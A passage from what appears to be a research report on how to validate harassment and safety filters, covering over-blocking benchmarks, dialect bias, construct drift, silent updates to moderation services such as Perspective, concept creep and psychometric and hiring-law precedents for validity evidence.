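Li and colleagues argue that larger models will not solve the problem because a better embedding preserves topic as faithfully as harm. Qwen3Guard's results suggest this is too pessimistic for models that judge text instead of comparing embeddings. Average AUC over nine languages rose from 0.65 for the small model to 0.81 for the large one. However, AUC hardly improved in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script, and stayed below 0.60 in both.

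A filter that sees only a single message cannot tell some harmful cases from harmless ones. Sabadin and colleagues imagine a 13-year-old receiving the message "don't tell your mum about our chats" from an unknown adult, and then from an older sibling planning a surprise present.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Over-blocking is the best-known result of confusing resemblance with harm. Researchers usually measure it with XSTest and a similar collection, OR-Bench.

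*PGuard* (2026) compares how often several current filters blocked harmless requests in these two collections. On average, the best version of PGuard blocked 6.1 percent, and a competing filter blocked 22.4 percent. On ordinary harmless text, versions of PGuard blocked between 3.7 and 5.1 percent of requests. The filter described in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), which reasons before it decides, wrongly flags 4.8 percent of XSTest's harmless requests. Filters can therefore avoid frequent over-blocking, at least on well-known tests.

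Because most messages are harmless, even a low false-positive rate can block many of them. In the earlier example, 9,800 of the 10,000 messages are harmless, so a classifier with a false-positive rate of 4 percent would block 392 harmless messages, nearly twice the total number of harassing ones.

*GLiGuard* (2026) examined a filter's mistakes individually. Most of the genuine false positives came from alarming words in harmless contexts, which fits the topic explanation. But many apparent mistakes, both false positives and false negatives, had doubtful labels. Some over-blocking figures therefore partly measure disagreement about the policy.

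A filter can have a low rate of over-blocking without recognising harm. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on "pseudo-harm", harmless requests that share words or topics with harmful ones. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety had an F1 score of 1.000 on one such set but 0.010 on a set of harmful requests. A filter that hardly ever blocks anything would get similar results. Kuamr and colleagues work for a company whose own filter is in the comparison, so the ranking of products deserves some caution, but the case for reporting both kinds of error doesn't depend on that ranking.

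### African American English

Dialect is another source of irrelevant variance, and African American English is the best-documented case. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets, then ran the classifiers on tweets from people whose language closely matched that of mainly Black or mainly white areas of the United States. One classifier labelled 17.3 percent of the tweets from the Black-aligned group offensive, compared with 6.5 percent from the white-aligned group. In nine of 11 comparisons, the classifiers gave a negative label significantly more often to tweets in language associated with Black Americans.

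The two groups of tweets also differed in content, so these gaps could partly reflect real differences in how often people swear. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same offensive word, most of the gaps shrank, but bias remained.

Part of the problem lay in the labels. Sabadin and colleagues describe another 2019 study, by Maarten Sap and colleagues, in which annotators called fewer tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted 75,023 labelled tweets into 30 topics. One topic, made up largely of swear words, was strongly associated with both African American English and the label "abusive", although several of its most typical tweets weren't clearly meant to hurt anyone. This complicates the third validity card, because an analyst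 who controlled for topic in these data would also remove much of the effect of dialect and might wrongly conclude that the score treated dialects equally.

Kim and colleagues avoided this difficulty by comparing versions of the same prompt. They used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 Standard English prompts in each of five other varieties of English. The table shows the share of prompts that three filters flagged in Standard English and in African American English.

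| Filter | Harmless, Standard | Harmless, African American | Harmful, Standard | Harmful, African American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 15.6% | 32.4% | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| LatentGuard | 3.8% | 8.1% | 37.3% | 52.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.2% | 0.1% | 30.0% | 26.9% |

LatentGuard is the closest of these to an exemplar filter, because it measures a prompt's similarity to stored embeddings of harmful concepts. It flagged twice as many harmless prompts in African American English as in Standard English, an increase of 4.3 points in its false positive rate. To test whether any unusual text would have this effect, Kim and colleagues added typing errors to the Standard English prompts until their embeddings had moved as far as those of the dialect versions. The errors alone raised LatentGuard's rate by 3.1 points, so only 1.2 points of the increase were specific to dialect. For NSFW-T, an openly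 available classifier, the errors made almost no difference, and nearly all of the 16.8-point increase was specific to dialect.

LatentGuard's extra flags on harmful prompts are correct decisions, although Kim and colleagues describe them as over-flagging. They still mean that the same harmful request is more likely to go undetected in Standard English. OpenAI's service instead caught fewer harmful prompts in African American English than in Standard English. The difference also depended on the dialect, as NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts about as often in Indian English as in Standard English, but less often in Jamaican English.

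No native speakers wrote or checked the prompts. One rewrite changed a skateboarder's "dynamic jump trick" to "a sick jump trick", and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. The word "sick" may explain some of that rise. The study is strong evidence that filters react to changes in wording even when the request stays the same, but weaker evidence about how they treat real speakers of these dialects.

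### Whether good accuracy is enough

An engineer might argue that it doesn't matter why a filter blocks a message, as long as its decisions match human labels.

That argument is reasonable as long as real messages have the same mix of topics and speakers as the test set. Suppose half the messages in a test set are harassing and half are harmless, and that 90 percent of the harassing messages mention homes but only 10 percent of the harmless ones do. A filter that detects only talk about homes would be right 90 percent of the time. If a site for people moving house adopts it, and half of the harmless messages there mention homes, its accuracy on a similarly balanced sample falls to 70 percent.

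Results for real filters can vary this much too. Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective flagged 3.3 percent of the harmless comments in one dataset and 42.3 percent in another. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured how much more often two filters blocked harmful requests than harmless ones. The first filter did slightly better than the second when the harmless requests were ordinary (a difference of 87 percentage points versus 80), but much worse when they were chosen to be difficult (22 versus 71).

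Average accuracy can also hide a failure on one group. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the classifier trained only on Standard English was 95 percent accurate on average, but only 68 percent accurate on its worst group. And if the labels penalise a dialect, as Sap and colleagues' experiment suggests, a filter that also penalises it will score better than one that doesn't.

Better labelled data can address most of these points. Accuracy would be good evidence that the filter measures harm if the test set included harmless messages on the same topics as the harmful ones, minimal pairs, and enough messages in each dialect, and if the operator reported results for each group separately. The annotators would also have to know the dialects, because these additions would not reveal a mistake that the annotators share with the filter.

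## How the meaning of the filter's score changes over time

A good test set shows how a filter performs on one day's messages, under one policy and with one version of the software. Suppose the fictional platform's filter blocked 180 of every 10,000 messages in January, 120 of which were harassing, and 140 of every 10,000 in December. A fall in harassment could explain this drop of about 22 percent, but so could three other changes.

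| What changed | Example | Why the total falls to 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Stalkers stop writing "I know where you live" and write "Nice new porch light" | The filter catches 80 harassing messages instead of 120 |
| Concept | The platform decides that crude insults between friends no longer count | Moderators release 40 of the 180 messages |
| Instrument | An engineer installs an embedding model that gives lower similarities | 40 messages drop below the threshold of 0.75 |

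All three are forms of construct drift, a change over time in how a filter's score relates to the harm it is named for. They need different responses. New examples would help in the porch light case, but they would be a mistake if the platform had just decided to allow more.

Health statistics have the same ambiguity. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* points out that rates of mental illness may be rising partly because people increasingly interpret experiences as disorders.

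### New words for the same harm

Many studies report that hate speech classifiers get worse as language changes. *HALTT* (2026), which traces hateful vocabulary over more than a century, cites earlier work in which performance dropped sharply on data from a distant period. The usual explanation is that words change meaning, as when "gammon" went from a kind of ham to a political insult in Britain.

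*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The F1 score of OpenAI's GPT-4o on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Most of the other models also got worse on hateful posts and better on harmless ones.

Much of that pattern probably comes from changes in the mix of posts. One small model had an F1 of 0 on hateful posts every year, apparently because it labelled every post harmless, but its F1 on harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. For such a model, the share of harmless posts is F1 / (2 − F1), where F1 is the score on harmless posts, so that share must have risen from about 50 to 71 percent. When hateful posts become rarer, false alarms make up more of a model's flags and its F1 on hateful posts falls, even if it recognises hate as well as before.

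GPT-4o's two F1 scores for each year imply that its recall was about 81 percent in both 2017 and 2022, while its false-positive rate rose from about 31 to 36 percent. The change in the mix alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.64, accounting for roughly four-fifths of the drop. The paper illustrates the decline with another model, mT0-large, whose recall was about 49 percent in both years.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues' other experiment is better evidence because it changes only the vocabulary. It uses 341 pairs of sentences in which the second replaces one word with a newly coined term but keeps the meaning. Six of the 20 models classified the two sentences differently in more than 10 percent of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9 percent. These models are now old, and many of the new terms, such as "doomscrolling", have little to do with hate.

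Drift also affects how filters score old messages. *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) labelled 1,000 Persian tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022. Existing models reached an F1 of 79 percent overall but did worse on the earlier years. A platform that runs a current filter over its archive may therefore misjudge how much harassment it used to have.

None of these studies tested a filter that compares messages with stored example phrases. Both the phrases and the embedding model in such a filter can go out of date, because neither changes until someone replaces it.

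### How concepts of harm widen

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts of harm. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) uses bullying as an example. In the 1970s, researchers used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone less powerful. The concept later spread to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning, online abuse and the conduct of adults at work. Haslam calls this horizontal creep. The concept also came to include milder acts, such as unintentional or unrepeated ones, and he calls this vertical creep. On the harassment blueprint, horizontal creep would add a row, and vertical creep would lower the severity at which a message counts as harassment.

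The evidence is stronger for horizontal creep than for vertical creep. According to *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024), studies of psychology texts found that the concepts of addiction, bullying and trauma had broadened. Studies of vertical creep, which tested whether people had come to use a word in less emotionally intense contexts, had mixed results.

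Haslam and colleagues also describe a meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the DSM, the American handbook of mental disorders. Using the same people isolates the effect of the new criteria. The meta-analysis found that the criteria had not loosened in general, although those for some disorders, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had expanded.

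People can also widen a category without meaning to. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and half of them came from the blue end at first. For some students, that share fell in steps after the first 200 dots and reached 6 percent by dot 351. By the end, these students were calling some dots blue that they had earlier called "not blue". When the share stayed at 50 percent, students' judgments didn't change.

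The effect persisted even when the experimenters warned students that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, and offered $10 each to the five most consistent. It reversed when blue dots became more common. In similar experiments, people judged neutral faces as threatening more often when threatening faces became rare, and rejected ambiguous research proposals more often when unethical ones became rare.

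The five experiments with dots were small, with 21 to 91 students from one university, but others have replicated the result. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found it again with 51 people online. They also found that when participants learned after each dot whether they had been right, they narrowed the category instead as blue became rare. In an experiment with shapes, people who had first done the task with feedback did not widen the category when they later did it without feedback.

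One explanation is that people partly judge an item by its rank among the items they have recently seen. As blue dots become rarer, a purplish-blue dot becomes one of the bluest they have seen recently. In support of this, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that the effect shrinks or vanishes if the rare category also gains more extreme members. They also trained a small neural network on a similar sequence. The network shifted in the opposite direction and missed 39 percent of the items in the rare category.

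How far the effect extends to social judgments is less clear. In an earlier study, 419 women called more bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common. Clearer Thinking, a group that repeats published psychology experiments, didn't find a significant effect when it repeated the study with 201 women in 2024. It attributes this mainly to a flaw in the original design, which showed few bodies in the range where judgments were most likely to change. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence against the effect.

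The participants in these experiments were not content moderators, but moderators often work under similar conditions. In the example with 10,000 messages, 67 percent of the blocked messages are harassing, compared with 0.8 percent of those the filter lets through. A moderator who checks the messages let through may gradually come to call milder messages harassing than a colleague who reviews blocked messages would. If both supply examples, the filter will combine their two concepts of harassment, though nobody chose either one.

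### Silent changes in moderation services

A filter can change without any action by its users. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as a material change in a deployed system's behaviour without public disclosure. An undisclosed change to a safety classifier counts, even if the underlying model's weights stay the same.

The clearest case is Google's Perspective. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored about 100,000 text prompts in February 2023 that had published Perspective scores from before September 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell 46 percent, from 21,744 to 11,676 (the paper's text gives 49 percent). The prompts hadn't changed, so neither new slang nor a decline in abuse can explain the drop.

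The new scores also changed conclusions about other systems. HELM, a public comparison of language models, had used Perspective to score the toxicity of 37 models' outputs. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs, after HELM had been running for only about six months, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

Pozzobon and colleagues didn't ask people to relabel the prompts, so their results don't show whether the later version was more accurate. It may have stopped flagging harmless sentences or started missing harmful ones. *Bye Bye Perspective API* accepts that new slurs and coded language justified retraining the model, but objects that Google gave users no way to stay on an old version and kept no public log of changes.

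Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, will close the service after December 31, 2026, and won't directly help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to rescore old messages to check a published result. *Bye Bye Perspective API* comes with a public release of scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. These preserve a record of how Perspective behaved, but they can't provide a score for a new message.

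Other services also change. OpenAI says in its current guide that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model, so policies that use the scores "may need recalibration over time". It has sometimes offered a choice of versions. In the forum thread *Moderation Model Changed*, a user quotes an OpenAI notice that the "latest" version would update automatically the next day, while the "stable" version would stay the same. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that OpenAI's moderation service stayed constant between public updates, but that refusal rates changed over time in four of the five models it followed.

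If a filter puts its exemplars in a hosted model's prompt, its scores can also change when that model changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 hosted models hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable. The method detects small shifts in word probabilities, so some of the changes may have had little effect on a filter's decisions.

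### Redefinition by accumulation

When staff add examples after incidents, they can redefine a category without deciding to. Suppose a user reports a stalker who wrote "I saw you leave your house this morning", and the platform adds that message to its list of examples. A month later, another user reports a stalker who wrote "I saw you at the gym this morning", and the platform adds that too. The filter now blocks "Saw you at the gym this morning, coming tomorrow?" even when a friend sends it.

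Each message was reasonable to add because it was part of a stalking campaign. But the list stores only the words, not who sent them or what came before.

Small steps can also add up to a long distance. Suppose the first addition has a similarity of 0.80 to "I know where you live", and the second has a similarity of 0.80 to the first. If both steps go in the same direction, the second addition's similarity to the original phrase is

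2 × 0.80² − 1 = 0.28

If the directions are unrelated, it is 0.80², or 0.64. Either way, the original phrase would not have matched the second addition at a threshold of 0.75.

Under the highest-similarity rule, new harmful exemplars can only expand the category of blocked messages. Complaints may also lead to more blocking, because a person who receives a threat has a strong reason to report it, while someone whose gym message is blocked may just send another. In filters such as Class-RAG, new exemplars can take effect within minutes, which leaves little time to consider how an addition changes the whole category.

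Psychiatry also defines a category partly through a list. *Individual differences in the expansiveness of mental disorder concepts* describes official lists of disorders as "ostensive" definitions, which define mental disorder by pointing to cases. Critics dispute what belongs on the list whenever psychiatrists revise it, but the fictional platform's users can't dispute additions because they never see them.

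### Measurement invariance, item drift and linking

Test developers have long had to compare scores from different years. No published work seems to apply their methods to changes in exemplar filters, so the examples below are illustrations.

Measurement invariance over time means that the same amount of the construct produces the same expected score each year. A simple model is

score = *ν* + *λ* × harm + error

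where *ν* is the expected score of a harmless message and *λ* is how much the score rises with each unit of harm. If only *λ* stays the same from year to year, equal differences in score still reflect equal differences in harm. Comparing average scores between years requires *ν* to stay the same as well.

The platform could have people rate the severity of messages from both years from 0 to 10, using the same guidelines. Suppose *ν* rises from 0.30 to 0.38 and *λ* falls from 0.05 to 0.03. The average score for messages with a severity of 9 then falls from 0.75 to 0.65, while the average for harmless messages rises from 0.30 to 0.38. The filter has become worse at separating harmful messages from harmless ones, although the average score over all messages may have risen.

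Item parameter drift is a change over time in how a test question works. A vocabulary question about the word "pandemic" probably became easier in 2020 without any general improvement in vocabulary. An exemplar can drift similarly. If a delivery company adopted "We know where you live" as its slogan, people would start to quote it. Of the messages matching the phrase, 18 of 20 might be threats in January, but only 6 of 30 in December. Counting confirmed harassment separately for each exemplar would reveal this change, even though the filter's overall precision might barely move.

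Test developers also put some of the same questions, called "anchor items", in two versions of a test so that they can convert scores from one version to the other. Despite the name, an anchor item corresponds to a test message scored by both versions of a filter, not to an anchor in the filter's own list.

Suppose the platform scores 200 such messages with its old and new embedding models. The old scores have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and the new ones have a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Matching the means and standard deviations gives

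new = 0.62 + (0.10 / 0.15) × (old − 0.50)

The old threshold of 0.75 therefore corresponds to 0.79 on the new scores. If the platform keeps the threshold at 0.75, that has about the same effect as lowering the old one to 0.70.

This conversion corrects only a general shift in scores. The old model scored "I know where your new flat is" at 0.81, so the formula predicts a score of 0.83 from the new model. If the new model scores it at 0.70 instead, the general shift doesn't explain that message's score, and no single threshold will restore all the old decisions.

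### Attributing the change with a frozen test set

To find out why the filter's performance has changed, the platform can keep a fixed set of messages, score it with both the old and new filters, and have people label it under both the old and new policies. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a similar control set for HELM, to be rescored whenever a new model joins the comparison. The DSM meta-analysis uses a similar approach with patients.

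Suppose the frozen set contains 1,000 messages. Under the old policy, 200 are harassing. The new policy adds 50, mostly calls for others to pile on, and drops 10 insults between friends, for a total of 240. The table shows how many of the harassing messages each filter catches.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 140 of 200 (70%) | 144 of 240 (60%) |
| New filter | 150 of 200 (75%) | 180 of 240 (75%) |

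The platform's published recall rose from 70 percent last year to 75 percent this year. The table shows that this rise combines two larger, opposing effects, which the published figures alone don't reveal. With the old filter, the new policy lowers recall by 10 points because the filter misses most of the calls to pile on. Replacing the filter then raises recall by 15 points.

The order of the changes affects the result. If the filter changes first, it adds only 5 points, and changing the policy then makes no difference. Averaging the two orders attributes +10 points to the filter and −5 to the policy, which add up to the observed rise of 5. Reporting all four cells along with the averages is useful because the cells show that the new filter improved mainly on the harassment that the new policy added.

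The effect of language requires a fresh sample, which the platform collects in the same way as the frozen set. Suppose people label it under the new policy and the new filter catches 65 percent of the harassing messages. Recall has then fallen by 5 points since last year:

+10 (filter) − 5 (policy) − 10 (messages) = −5

If the fresh sample also has 240 harassing messages, the margin of error on the 10-point drop is about 8 points, so the true effect could be small. The drop also includes the effects of both new wording and any change in how common each kind of harassment is. For example, recall would fall if coded threats became more common, even if people worded them as before. Comparing recall within each cell of the blueprint would help separate the two effects, but would need a much larger sample.

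Raters' standards can also change over time. To check for this, the platform should ask its current raters to relabel part of the frozen set under the old policy without seeing the original labels. If they now find more harassment, their standards have changed. The batch should contain about the same share of harassment as the original batch, because Levari and colleagues found that this share affects people's judgments.

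### What a frozen set can't detect

A frozen set contains no slang or kinds of abuse that appeared after the platform collected it. If stalkers have switched to "Nice new porch light", the filter will keep its old recall on the frozen set while missing more and more real harassment. The set will also lack harmless new messages that the filter wrongly flags, such as those quoting the delivery company's slogan.

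Di Bonaventura and colleagues checked whether models that do well on fixed hate speech tests also do well on posts with known dates. The rank correlations between four fixed tests and the Reddit results ranged from −0.28 to −0.15. This suggests that a fixed test is a poor way to choose a filter for changing language. But with only about 20 models, none of the correlations differs reliably from zero, so they don't show that good test scores predict bad performance. The changing mix of posts also makes the Reddit scores less reliable.

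A frozen set can also become too easy. If staff use its messages as exemplars or adjust the threshold until the filter does well on them, the filter's score will rise without any improvement on new messages. Hiding the set from the people who edit the filter helps, but then outsiders can't check it.

### When a change in meaning is justified

When stalkers word veiled threats in new ways, it is a mistake to leave the filter unchanged. The platform still wants to block these threats, so adding "Nice new porch light" as an example keeps the meaning of the filter's score closer to what it was, as long as the filter doesn't then flag compliments from neighbours too.

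Widening the concept can be justified. A filter that followed the 1970s definition of bullying would ignore adults who gang up on a colleague. Haslam and colleagues regard the consequences of concept creep as mixed, because broader concepts can bring recognition to people whose suffering others had ignored but may also trivialise severe harms and restrict expression. The philosophy paper *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* gives the example of "racism", which once referred mainly to a belief in the natural superiority of some races and now often includes unintentional processes that exclude a group. Measuring a filter's accuracy can't show whether the narrower or the broader definition is better.

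The platform can at least find out whether anyone decided to make the change. If it announces that calls to pile on now count as harassment and explains why, users can object and researchers can relabel old data. If the filter instead starts removing these messages because raters have seen fewer serious threats, or because exemplars have accumulated, nobody has weighed the drawbacks. That is a fault in the process even if the wider category turns out to be a good one.

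Retraining Perspective may have helped publishers moderate comments, but it made toxicity harder for researchers to compare between years. To find out whether harassment fell between January and December, the platform has to score both months with the same version of its filter and have people check samples from both under the same policy.

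## What evidence a deployed filter could be required to show

A harassment filter can pass one test and fail another. Its scores may be stable but depend on dialect, or its example phrases may cover every kind of threat while nobody knows what happens to the people it blocks. Before requiring evidence, a regulator or customer has to decide which results matter for the filter's purpose and which would show that it is failing.

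### From a score to a decision

The American psychometrician Michael Kane began developing a method for this, called argument-based validation, in the early 1990s. The people responsible for a test first write down what they think its scores mean and how they plan to use them. They then list each inference that leads from someone's performance to the decision, and collect evidence for each one. Kane usually distinguishes four inferences. The last column is an illustration, because no published safety filter appears to come with such an argument.

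| Inference | Driving test | Harassment filter |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The marks reflect how the candidate drove | The similarity reflects what the message says |
| Generalization | Another route or examiner would have given about the same result | Another acceptable list of phrases would have given about the same result |
| Extrapolation | The candidate will drive safely alone, at night and in rain | The message is harassment as the platform defines it |
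| Decision | Giving licences at this standard does more good than harm | Holding the message back does more good than harm |

The message "I know where your new flat is" scored 0.81. The scoring inference is weak if one misspelling would have cut that to 0.60. The generalization inference is weak if the platform could as easily have chosen five other example phrases to define harm, and those would have given the message 0.50. The extrapolation inference fails if the sender was a friend helping with the move. Even if the sender was a stalker, the last inference, from score to action, still depends on whether the filter holds the message for a moderator or closes the account.

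Strong evidence for one inference can't make up for the failure of another. *Measurement Without Validity* makes a similar point by multiplying the share of validity that remains after each step. If an evaluation of an AI agent loses 30 percent of its validity when someone generates the tasks, 20 percent when a program simulates the users and 25 percent at scoring, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42 percent remains. The paper presents this as a conceptual bound, and the figures shouldn't be taken literally because nobody can measure "30 percent of validity" directly. But losses do compound, which explains why a filter with no single serious fault may still work badly.

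The more an operator claims for its filter, the more evidence it needs. If the platform described its filter as detecting "messages that resemble these five phrases", it would hardly need the third inference. By calling it a "harassment" filter, the platform claims much more. An operator that can't support the larger claim can still use the filter under the narrower description, which would give users a better idea of what it does.

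Kane also recognised that people who build a test tend to look for evidence in its favour. He thought this natural during development, but wanted a separate appraisal stage in which somebody looks for the weakest points. Stating in advance which results would count against the filter makes that stage harder to skip.

### A one-page validity file

The platform could put its argument on one page, beginning with the intended use: "The filter holds back a message until a moderator has read it if the message would frighten, humiliate or pressure its recipient, or if it calls for a campaign against someone. We don't use the filter to suspend accounts." A table would follow. The limits in its last column are invented, and a real platform would have to justify its own.

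| Inference | Claim | Evidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The score follows harm more than topic | Minimal pairs | Changing the topic moves the score more than removing the harm |
| Scoring | Dialect makes little difference | Messages that native speakers have rewritten in each dialect | False-positive rates differ by more than 2 points |
| Generalization | The choice of phrases makes little difference | Lists redrawn from several sources | Another list would let through more than 10% of blocked messages |
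| Extrapolation | The phrases represent the whole definition | Blueprint, reviewed by people who have experienced harassment, and functional tests | Recall below 50% in any cell |
| Extrapolation | Decisions match informed human judgment | Random samples of blocked and unblocked messages | Precision or recall below 50% |
| Extrapolation | The score measures harassment and not violent subject matter | Multitrait-multimethod matrix | The score correlates more with violence ratings than with harassment ratings |
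| Decision | Holding messages back helps more than it hurts | Recipients' reports, appeals and delays | Reports don't fall, or harmless messages typically wait over an hour |
| All four, over time | The other claims still hold | Frozen test set and a fresh sample | Recall drops by more than 5 points |

On the invented results given so far, the fictional filter would fail at least three lines. It catches only 10 percent of coded messages, another list would let through about a fifth of what the filter blocks, and its score correlates more strongly with people's violence ratings than with their harassment ratings. It would pass the fifth line, which is the closest to an ordinary accuracy report, with a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.60.

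If the filter fails a line, the platform could still keep it on. It could add phrases, or claim only to detect explicit threats and insults and ask moderators to look for the rest.

Several lines of evidence rely on human labels, which need evidence of their own. *Measurement Without Validity* proposes minimum levels of agreement between raters, corrected for chance: 0.70 for scoring safety, and 0.80 when the scores are used to decide whether to deploy a system or are reported to a regulator. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that it surveyed, 26 gave no such figure.

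Requiring operators to report the agreement figure seems sensible, but a fixed minimum could do damage. The three researchers who labelled the Bluesky posts reached 0.81 on a similar measure, while the African hate speech collections in Onuoha and colleagues' audit ranged from 0.13 to 0.75. A minimum of 0.80 would exclude all of the African collections. Operators might respond by narrowing their definitions to the harms that everyone recognises, since that is the easiest way to raise agreement.

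### What researchers check now

Nobody seems to have surveyed how the makers of commercial filters validate them. The nearest evidence comes from social scientists who use language models to measure concepts such as sentiment or ideology in text. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and late 2025, and found 27 that prompted a language model to measure a social concept, with 50 separate measurement tasks in total.

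For 39 of the 50 tasks (38 according to a figure caption), the researchers gathered convergent evidence by comparing the model's output with another measure of the same concept, usually human labels. Other kinds of evidence were rare. Eight tasks had no reported validation, and 28 of the other 42 had only one kind. Li and colleagues' review of 17 computational measures found a similar pattern.

The comparisons were often weak. In eight tasks, the researchers treated the output of an existing tool, such as a program that counts emotional words, as the correct answer, and in six of these they hadn't checked whether the tool worked for their purpose. In six tasks, researchers relied on human labels without reporting how well the labellers agreed, and in one project they compared the model with people on only 50 of 68,000 posts. Desai and colleagues warn that checking a new measure only against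 old ones can repeat the old ones' mistakes. A vendor who tests a new filter against the previous filter's decisions would run the same risk.

Definitions were also scarce. In 29 tasks, the prompt named the concept in a word or short phrase and left the model to interpret it. One used the word "offensive" without defining it. Only four tasks had a detailed definition with rules for what to include and exclude. Desai and colleagues want the definition written down so that people can check the results against it. They don't insist on putting it in the prompt, because other researchers have found that long definitions sometimes make a model less accurate. By the same reasoning, a platform whose filter form accepts only five phrases can still keep its full definition in the file.

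The review covers a small, early group of papers. One author and an assistant each coded about half of them, and the author then checked the assistant's work, so other coders might get slightly different counts. Some researchers may have done checks they didn't report. Still, people whose training includes measurement wrote these papers, and leading journals published them. It would be surprising if companies that add a filter to a product did much better without being asked.

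### Precedents from testing and hiring

Psychologists' code for this kind of evidence is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American associations. It advises testers to state each intended use of a score and support it separately. It lists five sources of evidence: the test's content, how people arrive at their answers, the relations among the items, relations with other measures, and the consequences of testing. The 2014 edition is current. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the committee revising it, and in 2026 AERA and NCME, two of the three associations, were still inviting comments. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that respondents asked for guidance on AI and machine learning.

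The *Standards* are professional advice, but American hiring rules tie validity to legal liability. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted jointly with three other federal bodies, require employers to validate a test only when it has an adverse impact on people of some race, sex or ethnic group. Agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The employer can then offer any of three kinds of evidence. One kind, content evidence, must show that the test is "representative of important aspects of performance on the job". A typing test could meet that standard for a typist but not for a manager who rarely types.

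Several provisions on employment tests would suit filters almost unchanged. An employer can't infer a test's validity from its name, advertising, popularity or the credentials of its seller. By that standard, calling a filter "harassment" is no evidence that it detects harassment. Evidence that supports using a test as pass or fail may also be too weak to support ranking people by their scores. Similarly, evidence that supports using a filter to send messages to a moderator may be too weak to support using it to delete them.

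The EEOC Guidelines also address two practices that can make a test look more valid than it is. First, test scores must not influence the job ratings that the employer uses to check the test. A filter operator would break that rule by showing moderators a message's score before they label it. Second, employers should avoid trying many tests or weights on one sample and reporting the best result, unless they use a safeguard such as checking that result on new people. Similarly, an operator who adjusts the threshold until the filter does well on a test set needs to check it on new messages. The Guidelines set no minimum correlation for all jobs, because the right level depends on what is at stake and on the alternatives.

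The current US government wants to abolish these rules. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel, June 2026) concluded that the validation requirements are unlawful. It argued that employers are liable only for practices that suggest intentional discrimination, and that the rules push employers to take race into account to avoid being sued. OPM (2026), the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related and based on a sound analysis of the job.

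The opinion doesn't repeal anything by itself. Crowell & Moring's client note *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) says it lacks the force of law. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* points out that the Guidelines remained codified after the opinion and that private plaintiffs can still sue. But Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent a proposed rescission of the Guidelines to the White House for review. Anyone who cites the Guidelines as a model for AI rules is therefore citing a framework that the agencies behind it are working to withdraw.

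Its legal troubles come mostly from how American law treats race, which has little to do with whether five phrases represent harassment. But a rule for filters would also have to settle who must present evidence first, which is disputed in employment law. The EEOC Guidelines allow no assumption of validity, while the Office of Legal Counsel treats hiring practices as "presumptively job-related" until someone shows otherwise. Users who want to challenge a filter usually can't see its phrases, threshold or error rates, so a presumption in the operator's favour would be very hard for them to overcome.

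### Where filters differ from hiring tests

A hiring test affects the people who take it, but a filter also affects people who never submit anything to it, such as the recipient of "New number, same me", who suffers when the filter misses that message. If the duty to show evidence depended on adverse impact among senders, a gap in coverage would never trigger it as long as the filter missed every group's threats equally often.

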